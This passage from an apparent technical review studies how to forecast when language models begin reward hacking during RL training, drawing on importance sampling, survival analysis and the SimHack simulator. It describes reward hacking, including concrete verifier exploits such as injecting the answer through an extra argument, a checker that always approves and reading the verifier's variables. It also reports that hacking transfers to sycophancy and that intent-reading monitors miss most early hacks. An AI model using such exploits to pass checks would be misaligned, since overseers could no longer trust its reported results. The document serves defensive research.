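Here $y_i$ is the opening of attempt $i$, and $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt ends in a hack and 0 otherwise. The weight is $p(y_i)/q(y_i)$, where $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model would write this opening unprompted and $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the engineer's source of openings (the proposal) would produce it.

Suppose that in one rollout out of 100,000, the model starts by remarking that the tests are fixed, and that half of those rollouts end in a hack. The true hack rate is then 5 in a million, and an engineer sampling directly would need about 600,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing one hack. A proposal that produces this opening 20% of the time would yield about 10 hacks in 100 attempts. Each hack has a weight of 0.00001/0.2, or 0.00005, so the estimate is 10 × 0.00005/100, or 5 in a million, which matches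 the true rate.

Suppose the model can also reach the hack by another route. A tenth of its rollouts open with ordinary reasoning about the task, and one in 1,000 of those ends in a hack. This route adds 100 hacks per million rollouts, 20 times as many as the first. If the proposal produces ordinary openings only once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 100 will almost certainly miss them, and the estimate will stay near 5 in a million even though the true rate is 105 in a million.

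The estimate is still unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. But it is too low in almost every repetition. Very rarely, a hack from the second route appears with a weight of 1,000 and produces an estimate of 10, although a probability can't exceed 1.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many attempts are enough. For a rare event, the number is roughly $e^{L}$, where

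$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{hack})}{q(x)}\right]$$

is an average over the hacks $x$ that the model would produce naturally. They also proved that with far fewer attempts, the estimate will probably fall well short of the truth, provided that the logarithm doesn't vary too much between hacks. In the two-route example, the formula gives about 4 million attempts. Direct sampling would need only about 10,000, so a badly chosen proposal can be much worse than none.

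A standard safeguard is to take half of the openings from the model itself. No weight can then exceed 2, and the sample will include ordinary openings as well as suspicious ones.

Importance sampling can work well when the proposal is close to the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often five safety-trained models give harmful answers to 313 harmful requests. For each model, the proposal was the same model with a vector added to its internal activations to make it refuse less. They kept the proposal close to the original by mixing the two models' predictions and switching to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

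However, they could compare the two only on requests where 10,000 direct samples included at least one harmful answer. So the method's accuracy is untested for rates much below 1 in 10,000, although the paper reports estimates as low as 5 in a trillion. The tests also covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

### EleutherAI's indicator study

EleutherAI tried importance sampling on reward hacks, using djinn, its set of 1,200 coding problems. Each problem has a flaw and a hint about it that looks like a debug trace or a note on evaluation. EleutherAI kept only problems that the model DeepSeek Chat V3 had failed to solve. Of the 26 exploit types, it used 14 for training and 10 for testing, and dropped the other two because they produced poor problems.

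EleutherAI trained the model under study, GPT-OSS-20b, by supervised fine-tuning because this was cheaper and more predictable than reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Here the solutions were exploits, so the model didn't have to discover hacks by trial and error.

To get the openings, EleutherAI fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-OSS-20b, the donor, on exploits of the test types with the reasoning left out. When the donor attempted the problems with reasoning, it produced a working exploit about 34% of the time, and its reasoning usually showed that the exploit was intentional. EleutherAI used the first words of this reasoning as the openings. They hoped the donor's reasoning would still resemble the original model's, since fine-tuning hadn't trained it directly.

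The donor method worked better than the alternatives. At the first checkpoint, a typical five-word opening from the donor had a probability of about 1 in 7 million under the model being studied, and 4.1% of attempts that began this way ended in an exploit. For openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the probability was about 1 in 3 trillion and the exploit rate was 0.5%. The donor method requires working exploits to train on, so an engineer can use it only for flaws that somebody has already found.

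Even with these openings, the early estimates were far too low.

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

EleutherAI reports that the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude at the first three checkpoints. They came within a factor of six of the measured rate only at checkpoint 44, when direct sampling could already find hacks easily. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. Each early estimate depended on between one and ten successful exploits with very unequal weights, so a large random error is unsurprising. Some estimates exceeded 100%, probably because of a few very large weights.

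EleutherAI then asked whether the trend in the estimates could predict which exploit types the model would learn. For each type, it fitted a line to the estimates against the logarithm of the checkpoint number and used the slope as a score. A type counted as a positive if its hack rate passed 10% at any point in training. EleutherAI measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative (random guessing would give 0.5). With donor openings, the AUC was 0.90 from the first two checkpoints and 1.00 from the first three. With openings from a fine-tuned Qwen model it was 0.63 and 0.82, and with openings from Claude it was 0.27 and 0.52.

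The perfect score is limited evidence, as EleutherAI acknowledges. There were only 6 positives and 10 negatives, and 8 of the negatives came from models that hadn't been trained on exploits. The score therefore mostly measured whether the method could distinguish models learning to hack from models trained on something else. An engineer needs to know which exploits will emerge within a single run, and only the other two negatives test whether the method can predict this. A random ranking would put both below all six positives 1 time in 28, so their correct placement is mildly encouraging.

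The post is also unclear about whether the exploits were new to the model. It describes the model as trained on the 14 training types in one place and on the 611 problems of the test split in another. The step and epoch counts fit the second version slightly better. If that version is right, the study shows that the trend can track exploits that a model is being taught directly, which is easier than predicting exploits it will pick up by generalizing.

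An engineer could still add the slope, computed separately for each verifier, to a hazard model as a feature that changes during training. The engineer would have to estimate its coefficient from their own runs, because nobody has tested whether the slope predicts first hacks on individual problems under reinforcement learning.

### Which exploits came first

At checkpoint 1, the model produced two exploits in several thousand attempts, each of a different type. Four other types didn't appear until checkpoint 25.

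| Exploit type | What the program has to do | First seen |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier logic override | Include a certain string in a comment | Checkpoint 1 |
| Argument injection leak | Accept an extra argument containing the expected answer, and return it | Checkpoint 1 |
| Validator honor system | Supply its own checking function that always approves | Checkpoint 25 |
| Import hook side channel | Import a helper module where the verifier has left the answer | Checkpoint 25 |
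| Inspect module abuse | Search the verifier's local variables for the answer | Checkpoint 25 |
| Trace profiler hook oracle | Install a tracing tool that reads the answer as the verifier runs | Checkpoint 25 |

Simpler exploits tended to come earlier, which agrees with the finding that extra reasoning steps delay a hack. The validator honor system is an exception. Its exploit came later than its simplicity would suggest, since a function that always approves takes one line. The importance-sampling estimates would have helped little in predicting this order, because at the early checkpoints they were only slightly lower for the types hacked late than for those hacked early. The number of steps each exploit needs may be a better guide.

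EleutherAI also searched the model's reasoning before successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 6, three of the four exploits had no such word in the reasoning. Checkpoint 15 is better evidence because it had 56 exploits, of which 62.5% had no such word. By checkpoint 44, the share had fallen to 16.7% of 192 exploits. The early hacks looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had happened to end in exploitative code. For example, a model might copy the special string into a comment because the problem statement seems to require it. A word search can miss a plan described in other terms, so some of these hacks may have been deliberate.

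This is the two-route problem from the invented example. The donor's openings led to deliberate hacks, while most of the early hacks came from ordinary reasoning that the openings rarely matched. The slope may therefore be a better guide to when deliberate hacking will spread than to when the first hack will occur. A monitor that reads the reasoning for signs of intent would have missed most of the early hacks too. To estimate first-hack times, engineers should keep some direct samples from the bare prompt, and judge each hack by what the code does. They can record in a separate column whether the reasoning mentions the exploit.

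*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require guessing how the hack begins. The model starts many responses from the bare prompt, and at several points the software groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to reach the rare event, judging from the model's internal activations. It copies responses in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same. If two responses with weights of 0.01 become ten, each has a weight of 0.002. The estimate is unbiased however the software forms the groups, but it improves on direct sampling only if the activations help predict the event. Liu and colleagues tested the method on safety tasks such as toxic story-writing. An accidental hack might not be predictable from the activations until the model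 writes the code.

### Forecasting the worst problem from a small sample

An engineer who can afford to sample only some of the problems may want to know how hackable the worst of the others could be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied the same question for prompts to a deployed model, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They estimated the probability $p$ that each prompt would elicit some harmful behaviour, and converted it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, the theory suggests that near the top of the range

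$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ will exceed, which is $-(\log n+b)/a$.

On this line, $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose that one problem in 100 has a hack rate above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a rate above 1%. Then $-\log p$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Reducing it by another third gives 3.1, so one problem in 10,000 should have a rate above about 4.6%. After one more reduction by a third, one in 100,000 should have a rate above 13%.

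Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the others must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

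In most of these tests, $p$ was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. Angell and colleagues instead used their importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They made 25 rewrites of each of 309 requests, and used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst case among the rest with good accuracy. The test was fairly easy because the rewrites were split at random, so almost every request had rewrites in both groups.

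The forecasts can fail badly when the sample lacks a rare kind of prompt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested eleven models on real user prompts marked as toxic, and their forecasts of the risk that a reply would start with an offensive word were too low for every model. Their analysis separates random error, which on average makes the usual forecast slightly too high, from errors that depend on the shape of the model's risk scores. If the riskiest kind of prompt is missing from the sample, the line describes only the other kinds. They propose fine-tuning the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in a password-guarding game and a simulated maze. This is less useful to an engineer auditing training problems, because it changes the model whose risk they want to measure.

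Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event, here a very long reply, in stages rather than by extrapolation. They find the prompts that produce the longest replies, search near those for prompts that produce still longer ones, and multiply the probabilities of the stages, so that three stages of 10% each give 0.1%. As few as 200 evaluations were enough, even for commercial models whose internals they couldn't see. The method needs a graded measure of how close each reply comes to the event, such as its length, so a verifier that only passes or fails a program isn't enough.

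All of these forecasts describe a model with fixed weights. They could help an engineer decide whether to audit more of the pool before training, but they don't show which unsampled problem is dangerous or when the model will hack it. The missing-kind error is also serious for training problems, because a bad verifier may cover only a few of them. If 3 problems in a pool of 1,000 share such a verifier, a random sample of 100 has a 73% chance of missing all three. Sampling a few problems from every verifier would avoid this, but the engineer would then have to weight the scores by the number of problems each verifier covers before fitting the line.

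## Updating the forecast from early hacks on other problems

During training, the engineer can see which problems the model has already hacked and use those hacks to update the forecast for the rest. A hack may be evidence of a weakness that similar problems share, and rewarding it may also make the model more likely to hack other problems. Either effect would make early hacks useful for forecasting, but repairing a hacked problem protects the others only if rewarding its hacks makes the model more likely to hack them.

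### Forecasting from a landmark

Doctors have a similar task when they update the prognosis of patients who are still alive, and one of their methods is called landmarking. To apply it to hacking, the engineer picks a visit $s$, the landmark, and keeps only the problems that are still in the pool and unhacked. They compute each problem's features from data recorded up to that visit, then forecast whether the model will hack the problem within the next $w$ visits. If $T$ is the visit of the first hack and $h_u$ is the hazard at visit $u$, the forecast is

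$$P(T\le s+w\mid T>s)=1-\prod_{u=s+1}^{s+w}(1-h_u).$$

The rule about past data guards against immortal-time bias. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a problem is at more risk after the model hacks a neighbour, meaning another problem with the same verifier. When the run ends, they put the problems that had a hacked neighbour before their own first hack in an exposed group and the rest in an unexposed group. They then draw a survival curve for each group from visit 1. A problem whose neighbour was first hacked at visit 4 can be in the exposed group only if it was still unhacked then. The exposed group will therefore look safer in the early visits, even if a neighbour's hack has no effect. *From Risk Sets to Martingales* (2022) describes the same error in studies that group patients by whether they later responded to treatment. The engineer can avoid it by grouping the problems by what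 has happened up to the landmark and starting the curves there.

The data used to fit the model need the same care. *Dynamic prediction of survival using multivariate functional principal component analysis* (Gomon, Putter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "strict" from "relaxed" landmarking. Strict landmarking fits the model only to patients still at risk at the landmark, using their measurements up to that time. Relaxed landmarking fits it to everyone's full history and cuts off only the records of the patients to be forecast. Relaxed landmarking gave substantially worse predictions. The same could easily happen with hacking, because a problem's reward often jumps after its first hack. A model fitted to full histories might rely on that jump, which no unhacked problem has had yet.

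Strict landmarking needs examples of what happened after a landmark. An engineer can get these from logs of earlier runs or, in a first run, from an earlier landmark in the same run. At step 200, for example, they could fit a model to what happened over the previous 100 steps to the problems that were unhacked at step 100, then apply it to the problems that are still unhacked. This assumes that the features have the same effect after step 200 as before it.

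The forecast window should be fairly short, because features recorded at the landmark go out of date. *Landmarking with Latent Class Mixed Models for Dynamic Prediction of Time-to-event Data* (2026) calls this problem "ageing covariates" and cites it as a reason to cut off follow-up at the end of the window. The window should also allow for the training schedule. When a pass through the pool takes 62 steps, the model will visit only about half of the problems in the next 30 steps. If the engineer knows the order, they can assign zero risk to the problems the model won't visit in that window.

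Landmarking also discards information. *Retarded kernels for longitudinal survival analysis and dynamic prediction* (2021) points out that the usual version uses only the latest value of each feature and leaves out everyone who had the event before the landmark. The loss matters most when few cases remain. In *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction*, Van Eekelen, Putter and colleagues (2019) compared landmarking with a model fitted to all the data, in which each couple has its own fixed chance of conceiving per cycle. They simulated 6,000 couples trying to conceive and forecast pregnancies over the next 13 menstrual cycles from each of 27 landmarks.

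At the last landmark, only about 228 couples were left. The typical error in the average forecast was 2.4 percentage points for separate landmark models and 1.6 for the model that used all the data. When no couples dropped out, about 3,500 remained at the last landmark, and landmarking had the smaller error (0.4 points, versus 0.7 for the model that used all the data). An engineer with a few dozen hacks is much closer to the situation with 228 couples and should probably fit one model to all the visits, as long as each row contains only what was known before that visit.

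Forecasts for individual couples were much worse. At the start they were off by about 35 percentage points with either method, because the couples differed far more than their two recorded features could show. Forecasts for individual training problems will probably be poor too if the recorded features miss most of what makes a problem hackable, but a forecast of how many problems in a group the model will hack can still be good.

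### Ten problems after the second visit

The invented record has only ten problems, so the forecast can be updated by hand. After visit 2, the model has hacked A, B and C, and engineers have withdrawn J. Six problems remain, D to I, and only E's prompt displays the tests. So far, the problems with visible tests have had 3 first hacks in 9 visits, and those with hidden tests have had none in 10.

The raw hazards are 33% and 0%, but ten visits are too few to show that a hazard is zero. A prior distribution for the hazard makes the estimates less extreme. Beta(1, 9) is a convenient choice, with a mean of 10% and the same weight as ten earlier visits with one hack. After $y$ hacks in $n$ visits, the distribution becomes Beta($1+y$, $9+n-y$).

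| Tests | Problems still at risk | Hacks / visits | Updated distribution | Average hazard | Chance of a hack in the next three visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | E | 3 / 9 | Beta(4, 15) | 21% | 49% |
| Hidden | D, F, G, H, I | 0 / 10 | Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 14% each |

The last column averages over the uncertainty in the hazard. For a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution, the chance of three clean visits is

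$$\frac{b(b+1)(b+2)}{(a+b)(a+b+1)(a+b+2)}.$$

For E, the chance of no hack is (15 × 16 × 17)/(19 × 20 × 21), or 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of a hack. For each of the others, the chance of no hack is 19/22, or 86%.

The choice of prior affects the percentages more than the ranking. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), E's chance would be 71% and the others' 21%. If the engineer has an earlier run on similar problems, that run's average hazard is a better basis for the prior than either of these guesses.

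The calculation also assumes that all problems with visible tests have the same hazard. E has survived two visits, during which the model hacked three of the five problems in its group, so E may well be harder to hack than those three. The beta-geometric model that van Eekelen and colleagues tested allows for such differences by giving each case its own hazard $p$, drawn from a beta distribution. If the average hazard is $\mu$ at the start and $\theta$ measures the spread, the average among cases that survive $s$ visits is $\mu/(1+s\theta)$.

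Suppose the hazards of problems with visible tests follow Beta(0.4, 1.5), which has the same 21% average but puts many problems near zero and a few very high. After two clean visits, E's chance of a hack in the next three would be only 23%. Three hacks are too few to tell whether 49% or 23% is more accurate. Several runs on the same problems would help by showing whether the model hacks the same ones early each time.

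### When a low-risk problem comes first

The model hacked D at visit 3 and E at visit 4. The forecast had put E well ahead of D, so it got the order wrong.

This is weak evidence against the forecast. Each of the five problems with hidden tests had a low risk, but the model had a 44% chance of hacking at least one of them within three visits, almost as high as the chance for E. Under the same assumptions, it had a 30% chance of hacking one of the five before E.

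The hack on D should still change the forecast. The problems with hidden tests now have 1 hack in 15 visits, which raises their average hazard from 5% to 8%. Each of the other four has a 15% chance of being hacked over visits 4 and 5. Before D's hack, the forecast for two visits would have been 10%. E's chance over two visits has barely changed, from 37% to 35%.

The engineer can also test whether visible tests matter at all by comparing a model with separate hazards for the two groups to one with the same hazard for every problem. With a Beta(1, 9) prior on each hazard, the data up to visit 2 favour separate hazards by about 3.2 to 1. D's hack lowers this to 1.5 to 1, and E's hack at the next visit raises it to 3.0 to 1. None of these ratios is decisive, and an engineer who dropped the feature after visit 3 would have done so because of D's hack alone.

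Reading D's rollouts would be more useful. If the model hacked D with the same trick it used on A and B, a feature that recorded the earlier hacks might have raised D's forecast in time.

### Features that change during the run

The most obvious such feature is the number of problems with the same verifier that the model has already hacked. Let $N_i(s)$ be this number for problem $i$ just before step $s$, leaving out the problem itself. The regression for the hazard becomes

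$$\log\bigl(-\log(1-h_{it})\bigr)=\log G_{it}+\alpha(s_{it})+\beta^\top x_i+\gamma\log\bigl(1+N_i(s_{it})\bigr).$$

The logarithm makes the first neighbouring hack count for more than the tenth. If $\gamma$ were 0.7, one hacked neighbour would multiply the hacking rate per rollout by 1.6, and three would multiply it by 2.6. For a problem with a starting rate of 0.3% and 16 rollouts per visit, the hazard would rise from 4.7% with no hacked neighbours to 7.5% with one and 11.9% with three.

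The count should include only hacks from earlier steps. All the rollouts in a batch come from the same weights, so a hack on one problem can't have influenced another problem in that batch. If a person confirms hacks 20 steps after they occur, a forecast made at step 100 can use only hacks from step 80 or earlier. The finished log also contains later confirmations, and using them would make the forecasts look more accurate than they could have been during the run.

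Other features can change in the same way. The share of all recent rollouts that were hacks may reveal a general increase that doesn't show up in the counts for single verifiers. A falling honest pass rate on a problem could be a warning, and so could hack attempts that received no reward.

It may also help to count rewarded hacks separately from reinforced ones. On an easy problem where all 16 rollouts pass, a hack among them gets an advantage of zero under GRPO. It's evidence that the model can produce the hack, but training on that rollout hasn't made the hack more likely.

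### How a hack on one problem can affect another

Training on one problem can affect another because the model uses the same weights for both. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) represents these effects as a grid with a row and a column for each example. Entries off the diagonal measure how training on one example affects a different one, and they are generally not zero.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) works out when the effect helps and when it hurts. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of success on prompt $i$. A small training step that raises $p_j$ changes $p_i$ by approximately

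$$\eta\,\nabla p_i\cdot\nabla p_j,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and each gradient $\nabla p$ is the direction in weight space that raises that success rate fastest. If the two directions are similar, both rates rise. If they conflict, training on one prompt makes the model worse on the other. The same reasoning applies if $p$ is the probability of a hack. Two problems that the model can hack by hard-coding the displayed answers probably have similar directions, and a problem that requires a different exploit may not.

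An average over all pairs of problems can hide these effects. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) found that the total influence of other prompts on a target prompt was close to zero when training covered five domains. The paper notes that the individual influences could all be weak, or strong helpful ones could cancel strong harmful ones. A single $\gamma$ for every hack in the run could be near zero for the same reason, so the engineer should start with problems that share a verifier or an exploit.

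The formula is symmetric for a single small step, but over a whole run, influence can be stronger in one direction than the other. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training on almost any other domain improved mathematical reasoning, while logic and puzzle skills gained very little from other domains. Results for pairs of domains also depended on which came first.

These studies measured honest skill, but there is also direct evidence that hacking transfers. Khalifa and colleagues found that models which had learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles also cheated on programming exercises. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%.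 The method trains this model specifically as a "Hacker", so the increases may be larger than in ordinary training.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) interprets such results as a general change in what guides the model, which stops relying on one loophole and starts following whatever signal the evaluator makes easiest to optimize. If that's right, hacks on any problem in the run should raise the forecast for every problem, including those with a different verifier.

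How much this happens seems to depend on the model. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS 20B used unfamiliar exploits without being asked far more often than Qwen 3 32B did. But when the prompt asked for exploits, each model found about 35% of them. So the models were about equally able to find new exploits but differed in how readily they used them. EleutherAI suspects that this is also why its Qwen models were so slow to hack under reinforcement learning.

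Qwen 3 models can still transfer a hack from one problem to another when both have the same loophole. In the runs by Deng and colleagues, every problem in a set had the same loophole, and small Qwen 3 models often came to hack in at least half of all rollouts. The weak transfer that EleutherAI found may therefore be specific to transfer between different exploits. An engineer could use one coefficient for past hacks of the same exploit type and another for past hacks of other types, and re-estimate both for each new model, because a coefficient from a Qwen run could badly underestimate the risk in a GPT-OSS run.

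### Spread or a common change

$\gamma$ can be positive even if hacks don't spread. Suppose one verifier is easy to fool, with a constant hazard of 20% on each of its 20 problems, and another is harder to fool, with a constant hazard of 5% on each of its 20. After one visit to every problem, the model will have hacked about four problems under the easy verifier and one under the hard one. At the second visit, the hazards are still 20% and 5%, so the verifier with more earlier hacks also has the higher hazard. A regression without a verifier effect would therefore give the count of earlier hacks a large positive coefficient, although those hacks caused none of the later ones.

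Social scientists have the same difficulty explaining why friends behave alike. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian, they may have become friends because both like thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing and jumping may be safer than staying. Restraining Joey would tend to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influences him.

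All three explanations have a counterpart in training. Rewarding a hack on one problem may make the model more likely to hack the next (influence). The problems may have the same hidden flaw (similarity). Or the policy may be changing in a way that makes hacks more likely everywhere, even if no hack has been rewarded. For example, training might favour shorter programs, and a program that hard-codes a few answers is very short.

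Shalizi and Thomas proved that if an unrecorded trait affects both who is connected to whom and how they behave, observational data can't identify influence without strong assumptions. Adding people's earlier behaviour to the regression doesn't solve this. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) explains why, using the example of two students who become friends because injuries have stopped them both from running. Both gain weight, one sooner than the other. Because they looked alike at the start, the second student's gain appears to result from the first's. Two problems with the same flaw could produce the same pattern if a clearer prompt made the flaw easier to find in one of them.

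In social science, Ogburn considers it potentially a good solution to include an effect for each community if the communities are known and clearly separated, but they often aren't. In training, the engineer knows exactly which problems share a verifier, so a verifier effect can account for much of the similarity. It will miss flaws shared by problems with different verifiers, such as a mistake in a template that several test suites copied. The baseline $\alpha(s)$ can absorb a change that affects every problem equally at a given step, but not one that matters only for some problems. For example, a preference for short programs might matter only where the prompt displays the answers.

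Shalizi and Thomas suggest a test that doesn't use the connections between people. The analyst repeatedly splits the people into two random halves and checks whether one half's past behaviour helps predict the other half's behaviour. In their basic set-up, it helps only if people influence each other. The test wouldn't work for problems in a training run, because a general change in the policy would raise hacking in both halves, and each half would then help predict the other even without influence.

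An engineer who only wants a forecast doesn't need to know the cause, as long as the new run resembles the ones used to fit the model. Fixing hacked problems during the run breaks that resemblance. Suppose the policy is drifting towards hacks on its own, and engineers fix each hacked problem quickly enough to keep the count low. The model would forecast a low risk for the remaining problems, although the drift continues.

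### Experiments that can tell them apart

The engineer can get much better evidence by changing what the model trains on, whereas researchers can't easily change people's friendships. The following designs are proposals that no published study appears to have applied to the times of first hacks.

Varying the order of the problems takes the least extra work, because most runs shuffle them anyway. A problem that the model first visits at step 40 will come after most of the other problems with its verifier in some runs, and before most of them in others. If its hazard at step 40 is higher when the others came earlier, training on them raised the risk. Because the order is random, a hidden flaw in the verifier can't explain the difference. The comparison should use the number of those other problems visited by step 40 rather than the number hacked, which isn't random because it depends on how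 weak the verifier is and on the state of the policy.

Even so, this comparison measures the effect of all the training on those problems, including the honest solutions. The engineer can isolate the effect of the hacks by withholding their reward. They give a random half of the problems a secure verifier in one set of runs, and leave the flawed verifier on every problem in a parallel set. If the model starts hacking the unprotected half later in the runs where the other half is secure, rewarded hacks were spreading from one half to the other. If the times are about the same, a common change or a shared flaw is more likely. Part of any delay could also come from better honest training, because honest answers have a larger advantage when they no longer compete with hacks.

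Researchers can also leave some problems out of training and use them only for sampling. EleutherAI proposes doing this with "canaries", easily hackable problems in an evaluation set. If the hack rate on a canary rises, the cause can't be training on the canary itself. The rise could still come from rewarded hacks or from something else in the training, so canaries work best together with the secure half.

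*When Domains Interact* used versions of these designs to study skill at solving problems honestly. It trained models on one domain at a time and tested them on the others, and it also trained models on pairs of domains in both orders.

Every design needs several seeds, because one run shows only one way the policy's training could go. Adding problems to a run helps little, because their outcomes all depend on the same policy and so are related, like those of the people in Ogburn's network. If the outcomes of any two problems in a run had a correlation of 0.1, 992 problems would give about as much information on the average hack rate as 10 independent ones, and so would twice as many. Ten runs with 100 problems each would give about as much as 92 independent problems.

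To use less compute, the engineer can start from a checkpoint saved just before the first hack on a problem and train two sets of branches, rewarding that hack in one set but not in the other. Both sets begin with the same weights, so the engineer can compare their next hundred steps without repeating the whole run each time. This tests the influence of one hack at one moment, which could be small even if many hacks together have a large effect.

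### How SimHack models influence between problems

SimHack, the simulator by Deng and colleagues, is the most developed attempt to model how hacks on some problems change the risk on others. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack, and anything else, and updates them after every simulated training step. It does not represent the language model's weights.

The starting values come from sampling the untrained model. At each step, SimHack looks up which problems the training schedule puts in the batch and draws a set of rollouts for each:

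$$B_{i,t}\sim\text{Multinomial}(G_{i,t},\,S_{i,t}).$$

$S_{i,t}$ contains the three probabilities for problem $i$ at step $t$, $G_{i,t}$ is the number of rollouts, and $B_{i,t}$ is how many of them fall into each category. If each rollout of a problem has a 1% chance of being a hack, a group of 16 contains no hacks 85% of the time and exactly one 14% of the time. Two simulations of the same training plan can therefore diverge early, as real runs do.

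The simulator then updates a number $\Delta$ for each problem, which records how far training has moved the log-odds of a hack relative to "anything else". A second number does the same for correct answers. Suppose that a problem starts with 20% correct answers, 1% hacks and 79% other. If $\Delta$ for hacks reaches 3 and the number for correct answers hasn't moved, the odds of a hack relative to "other" are 20 times higher and the probability of a hack is 17%. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

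$$\Delta_{t+1}=(1+\eta_tA_t)\odot\Delta_t+\eta_t b_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate and $\odot$ means that each problem's values are multiplied separately. The term with $A_t$ amplifies or shrinks a change that has already begun. The term $b_t$ adds a new change. Every $\Delta$ starts at zero, and multiplying zero has no effect, so a problem's first movement must come from $b_t$. This is how a hack on one problem can raise the risk on another that the model hasn't yet visited.

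Estimating a separate influence for every pair would take far too many parameters. With 992 problems and two behaviours, $A$ and $b$ would need about 7.9 million between them. SimHack gives each problem and behaviour a short list of numbers as a sender and another as a receiver. The sender list describes how a hack or correct answer on that problem pushes the policy, and the receiver list describes how strongly the problem responds to each kind of push. To get $b_t$, SimHack works out the push from each problem $j$ in the batch, then averages over the $m$ problems:

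$$d_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{r\in j}a_r\,u_{j,c(r)},\qquad \bar d=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}d_j,\qquad b_{ik}=v_{ik}\cdot\bar d.$$

The first sum covers the $n_j$ rollouts on problem $j$ that are correct or hacks. Each rollout $r$ contributes the sender list $u$ for its problem and behaviour $c(r)$, weighted by its advantage $a_r$. The effect on behaviour $k$ of problem $i$ is the inner product of the average push $\bar d$ with the receiver list $v_{ik}$. $A_t$ is computed the same way, with its own sender and receiver lists.

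Suppose that each list has two numbers, $\eta_t$ is 1, and the batch's average push is (0.4, 0.1). A problem whose receiver list for hacks is (2, 1) gets 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.9, which multiplies its odds of a hack by about 2.5. A problem with the list (0, −1) gets −0.1, and its odds fall by about a tenth. Because senders and receivers have separate lists, one problem can strongly influence another without being strongly influenced by it.

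Deng and colleagues fitted these lists to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B by matching the predicted shares of correct answers, hacks and other rollouts to the observed shares at each step. They then forecast runs of Qwen3-4B, which is about seven times larger. They took the starting probabilities from the larger model's own rollouts and the rules for how those probabilities change from the small model's runs. SimHack simulated 100 runs for each training plan, which they call a recipe.

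### How well the simulator forecast whole runs

Deng and colleagues tested SimHack on eight recipes for the 4B model, with ten real runs of each. They compared the median simulated onset, the point when hacks reach half of all rollouts, with the median onset in five of the real runs. As a baseline, they predicted the same median from the other five real runs. They averaged the results over 100 random splits.

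| Recipe | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, seed 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, seed 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most often hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Least often hacked problems first | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
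| **Average** | **11.3%** | **23.5%** |

The zeros for the lower learning rate probably mean only that the runs ended before an onset. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack is still clearly more accurate, with a smaller error for six of the seven recipes.

SimHack predicted a recipe better than five real runs of it because its median was much steadier. Real runs are noisy, and the median of five can easily land far from the median of another five. SimHack's median comes from 100 simulations, and its systematic errors were small enough not to cancel that advantage. A baseline of 50 real runs would presumably do better. SimHack's lead nearly disappears in the early-warning forecast, which predicts the step by which a fifth of runs would have reached the threshold. The loss there was 0.079 for SimHack and 0.083 for the real runs.

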